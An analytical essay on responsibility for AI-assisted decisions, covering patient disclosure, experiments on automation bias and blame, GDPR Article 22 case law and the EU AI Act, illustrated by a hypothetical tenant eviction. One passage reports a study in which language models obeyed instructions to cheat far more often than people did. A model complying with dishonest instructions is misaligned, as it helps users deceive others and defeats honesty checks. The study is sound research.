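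Yet American law also requires doctors to disclose whatever would be material to a reasonable patient's decision. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) reports surveys in which 60 per cent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63 per cent said it was very true that they would want to be told. If reasonable patients resemble the people in these surveys, a doctor's use of AI looks material. Other places have gone further. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, European Union law has required disclosure since August 2026 when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, and Italian law requires it whenever AI plays a part in the patient's care.

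Kiener bases a duty to disclose on the risks. For instance, an attacker could alter a few pixels of a scan, too subtly for the human eye to notice, so that a program classes harmless tissue as cancer. Kiener argues that if such a risk is grave and likely enough, patients should hear about it, and that otherwise their consent is defective or the doctor has failed in a duty to warn them. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?*, replies that attackers are more likely to want insurance money than to harm patients, and that simple detectors catch nearly all such attacks. Nobody expects doctors to warn patients about ransomware either, though it has already shut operating theatres. The programs may also be biased, but doctors don't have to disclose their own biases.

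Hatherley's more important argument is that if a program is too unreliable to use, the fault lies in using it, and asking patients to accept its risks shifts responsibility away from the hospitals, regulators and developers who should have dealt with them. Asking also lets a doctor say that she did her duty by mentioning the program. Spector-Bagdady and London agree that consent cannot make up for missing evidence that a tool works. But once there is good evidence, they would still ask patients about tools that leave them a real choice, such as a chatbot that screens for depression before a first therapy appointment. Patients usually cannot decline an alert built into the hospital's records to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

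Hatherley also rejects the idea that patients must know about the software so that they can refuse it. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a right to refuse because they think patients may act on rational concerns about society's future, such as the concern that AI might take control of key institutions. Hatherley objects that this would let patients refuse any medical practice they had rational concerns about. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* suggests a more workable limit, that doctors should respect a refusal when there is a clinically reasonable alternative.

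These objections show that disclosure can't excuse a bad program, but there can still be reason to tell patients about a good one, because they often know things that the program doesn't. If the association had told the cleaner that a program recommended court action because of last year's late payments, he could have replied that he now had steady work. A notice saying "we use AI" would not have prompted that reply, and he might have missed the relevant program in a list of every one in the building. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* reports that Michelle Mello and her colleagues, whose framework the Stanford page describes, similarly think that telling patients about every tool is impractical and may overwhelm them.

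Telling patients about a program's advice also makes more work for the doctor. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* points out that a doctor who mentions the advice then has to explain what it was based on and why she followed or rejected it. Some doctors may stay silent to avoid this, but patients have reason to favour disclosure because having to explain makes the doctor more answerable.

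### What patients in Liège wanted

Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer at a Belgian university hospital, then interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians. The survey described a program that would help decide whether a man needed a biopsy. About 71 per cent of the men thought AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45 per cent wanted it in their own care, and the same share were unsure. Among the 28 who were unsure or unwilling, about half were highly concerned about accountability for errors.

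In the interviews, patients disagreed about disclosure. One compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he never asks about. Another wanted to know, so that he could tell how far the doctor's opinion had been influenced. But patients consistently wanted an identifiable doctor to be responsible. "Responsibility must not be left unclear," one said. "There has to be a physician behind it." They forgave doctors' mistakes more readily than software's, and Koshmanova and colleagues suggest this was because a doctor can explain herself.

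The doctors accepted that they would remain responsible, but complained that they had no control over how the software worked. One radiologist thought the software was not worth the money if doctors still had to check everything and remain responsible.

This was a small study at one hospital, and most of the men trusted the health service and had never knowingly encountered such a program. Tenants who distrust their landlord might be less relaxed about its tools than the man with the plumber. Still, the interviews suggest that being told about software matters less to many people than having someone to go to when it is wrong.

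### From being told to being able to appeal

Organisations often describe any contact with stakeholders as "involvement", but different kinds of involvement affect the decision owner's answerability differently:

| What stakeholders get | What they can do | What the owner must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Ask better questions | The decision, and the software's part in it |
| Consultation | Supply facts and objections | Also why she went against what they said |
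| A request for consent | Accept or decline an offer | The terms, and what she told them beforehand |
| A veto | Stop the decision | Why she proposed it; the panel must explain why it let it through |
| An appeal | Contest the decision afterwards | Her reasons, to someone who can reverse it |

None of these relieves the owner of explaining her own part. Consultation can add to what she must explain. If the panel warned her that a tenant's payments had gone astray before and she ignored the warning, she must give a reason, though without the warning she might have had an excuse. A panel with a veto is also counterfactually responsible for an eviction it could have stopped.

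Consent and vetoes suit only some decisions. If every tenant could veto their own eviction, the association could never evict anyone, so it can reasonably offer a veto only to a panel. It can ask an individual to consent when there is a real choice, such as between the fixed and flexible plans.

An appeal protects a tenant facing eviction better than consent could, because people usually consent before they know how a procedure will treat them and appeal once they know what went wrong. The tenant had no reason to worry about misplaced payments when he signed his tenancy agreement, but he could have produced his bank statements when the eviction notice arrived. He also doesn't need to have agreed to anything to appeal, which is presumably why Daniels and Sabin made appeals one of their conditions for procedures whose principles people dispute.

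Appeals only help people who make them. If only one wronged tenant in four appeals, the other three lose their homes, even if the association hears every appeal fairly. Appeals are also better at correcting individual mistakes than at changing bad rules. A tenant who owes eight weeks' rent because his employer pays him every three months will lose his appeal if the person hearing it can only check the figures, so the panel's advice on the threshold may help him more.

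Another danger is that the association will hold the right of appeal against tenants who didn't use it. On Scanlon's view of choice, a tenant who had a clear letter, enough time and someone to help him with the form has a weaker complaint if he did nothing. But the association still took his home over a debt he didn't owe, and missing the deadline didn't mean he agreed that he owed it.

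## Do owners use their choice, and who gets the blame?

An appeal can correct a wrong eviction, but the tenant would be better off if the housing manager had rejected the program's wrong recommendation. She can reject it, because the program only marks one of three options, but people with this power often don't use it. Psychologists call it *automation bias* when people rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, and *algorithm aversion* when they reject a program's good advice and trust their own judgement.

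### Catching a wrong recommendation

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. One of the most alarming estimates from medicine comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that the researchers had made up but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The effect may be smaller in a hospital, because a real product with that many errors would probably lose its users' trust.

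Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, but the researchers had put serious errors into the answers one group received. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed answers scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial did not test whether it helped.

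Warnings about particular answers seem to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors judged six cases with optional advice from a later version of ChatGPT, and the advice was wrong in three. Some of the doctors also saw how accurate the program was on standard tests and, for each case, a score with a traffic-light colour for how far to trust the answer. The score was the average of ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The housing association could similarly put a warning on the files of tenants with irregular hours, for whom the forecasts are poor. But the manager might then stop checking files without a warning.

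Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran a larger experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*, with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a plane's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. In the five easier rounds, they could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets followed the program's wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

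The cadets also paid more attention to how good the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they had read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when they had read that it was still being tested. It hardly mattered whether the adviser was a program or a person. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the cadets' caution, but they cannot prove it. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes.

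Rejecting good advice can be just as harmful. Kahn and colleagues cite the warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. They report that participants rejected the program's correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 45 per cent figure is probably misleading, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the program agreed with the participant's first answer. If 702 people each played five easy rounds and the program gave advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be 1,560 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 analysed. If rounds with agreement are included, a participant who was right and kept her answer after the program agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. Counting this way would also make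 the rates for wrong advice too low, because a participant who was already wrong had no correct answer to abandon.

### How often should an owner say no?

The number of recommendations a manager rejects doesn't show whether she uses her choice well. Suppose the program is right about 90 files in 100. She rejects a share *a* of its wrong recommendations and a share *b* of its right ones. For simplicity, suppose too that she chooses correctly whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation and wrongly whenever she rejects a right one. She does better than the program alone when

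0.1 × a > 0.9 × b, which means a > 9b.

If she catches six in ten of the program's wrong recommendations, she must reject fewer than one in fifteen of its right ones, or the tenants would be better off without her. The more accurate the program is, the harder it is for her to improve on it. If it were right on 99 files in 100, she would have to reject fewer than one in 165 of its right recommendations.

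An association that wants its managers to reject the right files has to know which mistakes people notice. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error. Participants caught 82 per cent of slips such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures for the wrong year or category. When they had to apply the rules about which figures counted, they caught only 31 per cent of the errors. A housing manager would likewise probably notice a rent of £4,800 a week, but she is less likely to notice that the program has counted a tenant as failing his last repayment plan when, by the association's own rules, he completed it.

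Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They made fewer corrections and let more errors through, but they also "corrected" fewer figures that were right, so their overall accuracy was about the same as that of the other half. Many organisations ask staff to explain in writing why they departed from a recommendation, but not why they followed one. Judging by this experiment, such a rule would discourage good and bad rejections alike. Asking for a sentence of explanation either way would be fairer.

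A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence or because people were already trying. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Among those surveyed about their views a week earlier, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

### Experts doing their own jobs

Most of these participants were doing unfamiliar work for strangers, which may make people careless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, often to predict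 things like whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Other studies of experts doing such tasks did find bias, but the effects were much weaker.

Judges are a useful comparison because they decide about real people and often reject a program's recommendations. Some American judges see a Public Safety Assessment, which estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. However, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that, in a randomised trial, giving judges the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. Most of the judges who followed the recommendation would presumably have made the same decision without it. An auditor who found that a housing manager agreed with the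 program on 70 per cent of files would therefore learn little unless he also knew how she decided without it.

Judges can also use a program selectively. In a study of sentencing, higher risk scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores and relied on the scores less over time. Another study, of 62 judges, found that some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they were better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had. A housing manager could help the cleaner with irregular hours in the same way, if she had time to learn about his new job. The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin observed a police department and a criminal court, where staff often resisted algorithmic tools. Where the tools took hold, however, discretion tended to move to less visible and less accountable parts of the work.

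### Do people with fewer options feel less responsible?

An owner who doesn't feel responsible for a decision has less reason to check it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether limiting people's options makes them feel less responsible. The 274 participants, recruited online, watched ten videos of a delivery drone that flew itself until something went wrong, such as bad weather or a camera failure. The screen then showed six possible actions. For some participants an AI left all six available, and for others it greyed out all but four, two or one as unsafe. Participants had seven seconds to pick an available action or reject them all. In the first nine videos the AI never greyed out the correct action. In the last, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how far they agreed that they were responsible for it.

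Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups, and responsibility did not differ significantly between those with two, four and six actions. People with a single action also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash or could have foreseen it. They decided faster and chose correctly more often, but those with two or four actions were no more accurate than those with six. So cutting the list to four or two brought no measurable gain in safety, while cutting it to one improved safety but weakened the feeling of responsibility that Faas and colleagues wanted to preserve.

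It is less clear whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. According to the abstract, their judgements about the AI and its developer did not change with the number of options. The results confirm this for the developer, but show a significant difference in judgements about the AI between participants with one action and those with six. The paper describes this difference only as judgements that "varied more", so it is unclear whether people who felt less responsible themselves thought the AI was more responsible.

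Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove poor options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They add that this could tempt designers to offer sham choices, such as one sound option beside one that no sensible person would pick. The temptation is real because participants in their study felt as responsible with two options as with six. All participants could also reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. A housing manager whose program offered her only a transfer or court action would probably feel that the eviction was her decision, even if the program had never shown her the option she would have preferred.

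The last crash was unavoidable in every group. By the counterfactual test, no participant was responsible, so the people with one option, who felt least responsible, judged their responsibility most accurately. The others felt responsible because they had made a choice, even though no option would have prevented the crash. They had also made more mistakes in earlier videos, which may have affected their answers. Participants were not experts and no real drone crashed, so a professional might feel differently.

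### Relief without any loss of responsibility

Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Germany, nearly all of whom used AI at least several times a week. They mostly used it to suggest diagnoses they might have missed or to check an opinion they had already formed. They agreed that responsibility for a decision stays with the doctor, who cannot justify it by saying that a language model suggested it. Yet they also described relief, because an outside perspective made decisions feel easier. Seven worried that AI could make doctors feel less responsible. One thought that a manufacturer could share responsibility only if it accepted legal liability for its product's answers.

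Someone can feel relieved and still be fully responsible, as a doctor is when she asks a colleague for a second opinion. AI appealed to these trainees partly because they had no senior doctor nearby to ask, whereas in a hospital they would have.

Relief becomes a problem if it leads a doctor to check less, and interviews are a poor way to find out whether it does. A doctor talking to medical researchers has a strong reason to give the professionally correct answer. Three of the trainees admitted that an AI answer had come close to influencing them too strongly, and the others may have had the same experience without noticing.

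### Asking a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured what people did instead of asking them how they felt. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program report for them. The program took its instructions in one of three ways, and the vaguer the instructions could be, the more people cheated:

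| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The 597 participants in this experiment could not choose whether to delegate. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose, and the results were very similar among those who delegated. The figure for the dial may exaggerate the difference, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. But Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared how far the reports exceeded the true rolls.

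Köbis and colleagues think this happens because people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who tells a program to report a six whenever the die shows a one must know she has told it to lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the program misreport without explicitly telling it to. This explanation fits the results, but the study does not yet show how responsible participants felt, because their answers to questions about moral emotions had no clear pattern.

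The head of housing could be in a similar position. She would hesitate to write a rule that sends tenants to court even when a repayment plan would work, and if she did write one, the board could read it. But she might well ask a supplier for a program that minimises arrears, and the program might learn to send those same tenants to court. Her instruction would sound reasonable, and it would be harder for anyone, including her, to see what she had asked for.

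In further experiments, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, either to another person or to a language model. In a task about reporting die rolls, they asked people and machines to cheat about equally often. In a task about declaring income for tax, they asked machines to cheat slightly more. People and models differed more in whether they obeyed. People told to cheat as much as possible did so in only about 25 to 40 per cent of cases, although they earned more by obeying. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 obeyed in about 60 to 95 per cent. An explicit ban at the end of the instruction reduced the models' obedience more than any general reminder about honesty did.

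This is an argument for keeping a decision owner between the program and the tenant even if she is no more accurate than the program. A manager who receives a list of families to evict can refuse, but only if she looks at the list closely enough to see that something is wrong.

### Whom do onlookers blame?

The people who judge a decision afterwards are usually not the ones who made it. For Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 adults each read one of three versions of a story about a legal decision that went wrong because someone had given too little weight to mitigating information. Readers then rated how responsible the human reviewer and the AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7:

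| The AI's part in the decision | Human reviewer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Wrote a recommendation that the reviewer could check and change | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly looked for procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

Liu and Li warn that as the AI did more across the three stories, the reviewer also had less authority and fewer chances to step in, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes lowered her rating. Readers also thought that the decision was less her own and that she had less control over it, but this explains little because they had just read as much in the stories. An experiment would have to vary one thing at a time to show whether, for instance, a capable AI lowers the reviewer's rating even when she has every opportunity to overrule it.

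The study has other weaknesses. Liu and Li can no longer establish why 18 of the 318 people they first considered are missing from the analysis, or whether some of them had already read a story. Readers also rated only the reviewer and the AI, so they could not rate the court, even if they thought it had been foolish to install the system.

People seem to assign some responsibility even to a modest AI tool. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy asked 940 people to judge a driver who had help from a warning system. When the system used AI, participants held it partly responsible for what happened, although they insisted that it was only a tool. They did not hold a system without AI responsible. They gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver had one.

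### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish expected blame to move the other way. In 2019 she described the *moral crumple zone*, the idea behind Yeung's warning about people who sign what a machine decides. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish thought that an operator who takes the blame despite having little control similarly protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on the operators and pilots. In the housing association, the manager would be the crumple zone, because her name is on the letter and the tenant has never heard of the supplier.

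Liu and Li's ratings seem to count against Elish. If blame simply fell on the nearest person, the reviewer's rating should have stayed high as her control shrank, but it fell by 1.69 points. Still, the reviewer who did little more than look for procedural errors received 3.87, close to the middle of the scale, which is a lot of responsibility for such a small part. The experiment with drivers gives Elish some support, because it suggests that a machine gets a share of the credit for successes more readily than a share of the blame for failures, which would leave the person with more of the blame.

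The evidence is hard to compare mainly because Elish and the experimenters studied different situations. Liu and Li told their readers exactly what the reviewer could and could not do. A tenant, a journalist or a board member usually starts with a name and a bad result, and may never learn that the manager had four minutes for each file. Blame might fall on the nearest person because onlookers don't know how little she controlled. Companies, unlike people answering a questionnaire, also have an interest in keeping onlookers uninformed. To test Elish's idea, an experimenter could tell one group of readers only who signed the eviction letter and tell another group about the four minutes as well. If the second group blamed the manager much less, an organisation could protect its staff from unfair blame by publishing how they work.

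Both effects might also occur in the same office. Kahn and colleagues mention psychological research that found people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equal. If onlookers regard following a recommendation as a kind of inaction, a manager will expect less blame for accepting a wrong recommendation than for rejecting a right one. She would then have a selfish reason to follow the program, whatever she thinks of it, while still taking some of the blame for its mistakes. Liu and Li's stories cannot confirm this, because none has a reviewer who overruled the AI and turned out to be wrong.

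### From ratings to responsibility

Ratings show whom people hold responsible, and people can be mistaken. Liu and Li's readers rated the AI more responsible than the reviewer in the third story, but under List and Pettit's conditions, a program that cannot judge whether a sentence is fair is not responsible at all. Some readers may have meant only that the AI caused the error. Liu and Li's scale cannot be used to check this, because it averages answers about blame, accountability, legal responsibility and the duty to prevent mistakes. A reviewer who had a full duty to prevent an error but deserved very little blame for missing it could have the same average as one who had a moderate duty and deserved moderate blame.

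Philosophers who follow Strawson might give the ratings more weight, since they think responsibility depends on people's practices of blaming and excusing. But the three hundred strangers rated a paragraph about a reviewer who had no chance to explain herself. When people ordinarily hold someone to account, she can reply, and they may change their minds. Courts and inquiries also hear replies, which is one reason their findings of fault can differ from public opinion.

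Feelings of responsibility are no better as a guide. The drone's overseers felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented, and a manager who trusts her program completely may feel no responsibility for an eviction she could have stopped with a phone call. Even if she feels that a decision is her own, there may still be an attributability gap.

The experiments on catching errors bear more directly on who is responsible, because blame depends on what a person could reasonably have noticed. If four people in five spot a kind of error, a manager who misses it has probably been careless. If seven in ten miss it, as Beck and colleagues found for errors that required knowledge of the rules, it seems unfair to blame her for missing it too, unless her training should have made her better at spotting it than they were. The association could measure this for its own staff by mixing invented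 files with known errors into their work and counting how many of the errors they catch.

The results also affect what the head of housing can say in her defence. Chockler and Halpern allow blame to depend on what a person ought to have known, and someone who designs a procedure for evicting people ought to know how often human reviewers miss a program's mistakes. Before the trials with doctors, she might have been able to say that she relied on the manager to catch them, but now she would need evidence that her managers do catch mistakes.

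## How do laws, courts and inquiries assign responsibility?

Readers of Liu and Li's stories could assign a reviewer some responsibility for a decision, but a court may have to decide whether her part in it counted at all. This matters in the European Union because its law restricts decisions that software makes alone.

### When does a signature count?

The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract with the person makes the automated decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person request human intervention, give their point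 of view and contest the result.

A person who consents to an automated decision under Article 22 can still object to it afterwards. European law also requires consent to be freely given, so a clause that applicants must sign to get a home would probably not count.

If the housing association operated in an EU country, it would say that Article 22 doesn't concern it, because the housing manager makes every decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used a similar defence in the first case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks and other firms. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and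 described its method in broad terms, but would not tell her which facts it had used or how it weighed them, because these were trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

The CJEU rejected this last argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that calculating a score is already an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise OQ could not have found out why she was refused, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it had not made, and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA reached the score. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci feared this gap when private contractors do part of the deciding. The CJEU closed it by making the contractor answerable, and nothing in its reasoning releases the bank. The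 CJEU left the German court to decide whether a German law on scoring provided a valid exception.

The association runs its program itself, so there is no outside agency to pursue, and a tenant would have to argue that the manager's choice was a formality. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this argument in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). According to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a human check must be more than a token one. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, including anything the person affected has added. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* also reports that an organisation remains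 subject to Article 22 if its employee just rubber-stamps profiles.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber's software flagged drivers for possible fraud, and the company said that a risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, the court found that Uber had not shown that these investigations were much more than "a purely symbolic act". Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that the court would not let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions.

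The manager with four minutes for each file has the authority to reject a recommendation, and probably the competence, but she can't consider all the relevant data. This last point is harder to prove. As with the American judges, the share of recommendations she follows would be weak evidence. Better evidence would be how long she spends on a file, whether she ever rings a tenant, and how she handled files before she had the program.

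In 2025 the Commission proposed making Article 22, now a prohibition with exceptions, more permissive. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposes the change. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text by the member states appeared to have dropped it.

### What Wisconsin allowed

Police connected Eric Loomis with a car used in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and a judge who had seen his COMPAS risk score sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company that produced it kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the facts used to calculate it. The court also accepted the judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

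The court also required reports that contain a score to warn judges that the company does not disclose how it weighs the facts, that the score describes groups of offenders and not the individual, that some studies had raised concerns about how such scores treat minority offenders, and that nobody had tested the program on Wisconsin's own population.

Both courts asked how much the score had counted. The two judgments don't conflict, because the GDPR doesn't govern criminal sentencing, but they relied on different evidence. The CJEU started from what banks usually did after receiving a poor score, while the Wisconsin court relied on what one judge said about his own reasoning. A judge can be sincere but mistaken about what influenced him. The radiologists misled by wrong suggestions would presumably have said that they had judged each image for themselves.

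The courts also protect people differently. In Wisconsin, the judge must know the score's limits and give their own reasons, but the company does not have to explain anything to the defendant. In the EU, whoever calculates a decisive score has a duty towards the person being scored.

### What an explanation has to contain

The CJEU explained that duty after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to know which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how, in terms that let her understand the decision and challenge it. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could help.

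For the cleaner, this might mean a letter saying that the program would have recommended a repayment plan if he had missed two payments last year instead of five. He would then know that his old missed payments had counted against him and that his new job had not counted at all. But such an explanation only describes what the program did with the data, and the association would still have to justify judging tenants by old payments.

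A firm can also no longer refuse access just by claiming a trade secret. It must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. Under the judgment, a country cannot exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret.

### Two organisations and an overseer

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, calls whoever develops a system and puts it on the market the *provider*, and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. Here the supplier is the provider and the association is the deployer. The strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include safety parts of products such as medical devices, and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential public services. The association's program might count as high-risk if the association decides who receives housing on behalf of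 a public authority.

The provider has to build the system so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what it must enable overseers to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its results correctly
- disregard or reverse any result
- stop the system safely

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The systems manager who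 left the payments program running would have breached a duty like this one, although a simple payments program might not count as AI.

This division gives the tenant someone to ask about each part, but it deals poorly with automation bias. The supplier can put a warning on the screen but can't do much about the four minutes, which the head of housing decides. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates too much on providers when the causes also lie in design and context, and that a duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce. The trials with doctors support this complaint, since flawed answers misled even trained doctors. The requirement that overseers have "necessary support" could cover enough time to read a file, but a court or regulator would have to interpret it that way.

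The third provision, the European Commission's *Article 86*, lets a person affected by a decision demand that the deployer explain its main elements and the part an Annex III system played in it. The decision must have legal effects or similarly serious ones, and the person must think it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" the system's output, so the association could not avoid it by arguing that the manager signed the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

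Most of this is not yet in force. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the amended dates.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Position in early December 2026 |
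|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever makes the automated decision | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 (oversight by design) | Provider | Applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 for product safety systems |
| AI Act, Article 26 (choosing overseers) | Deployer | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 (explanation) | Deployer | In force since 2 August 2026, but hard to use |
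| Revised product liability directive | Manufacturer | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |

Article 86 is hard to use because the EU postponed the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk but not the chapter that contains Article 86. If a tenant asked for an explanation this month, the association would probably reply that no system is yet legally high-risk. Courts might disagree, because Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list, but they have had little time to consider the question.

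Older programs are also exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, provided the same type and model was lawfully on the market before the new date. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private landlord that buys a program now and never updates it might therefore avoid the oversight rules indefinitely, which gives it a perverse incentive to keep old software.

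### Who pays for faulty software?

Under product liability, an injured person can claim compensation from a manufacturer by showing that a defect in the product caused her harm, without proving that anyone was careless. Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's 1985 directive covered software. The revised directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI systems. A court may consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by its own update or by its failure to supply a security update.

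The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Matthias thought nobody could fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. Strict liability avoids this problem because the manufacturer must pay whether or not it deserves blame.

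The tenant who lost his home to a misplaced payment would gain little from the directive. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for work, but not for the loss of a tenancy. He might recover something if the eviction caused a depression that a doctor had diagnosed, but he would do better to sue the association under his tenancy agreement.

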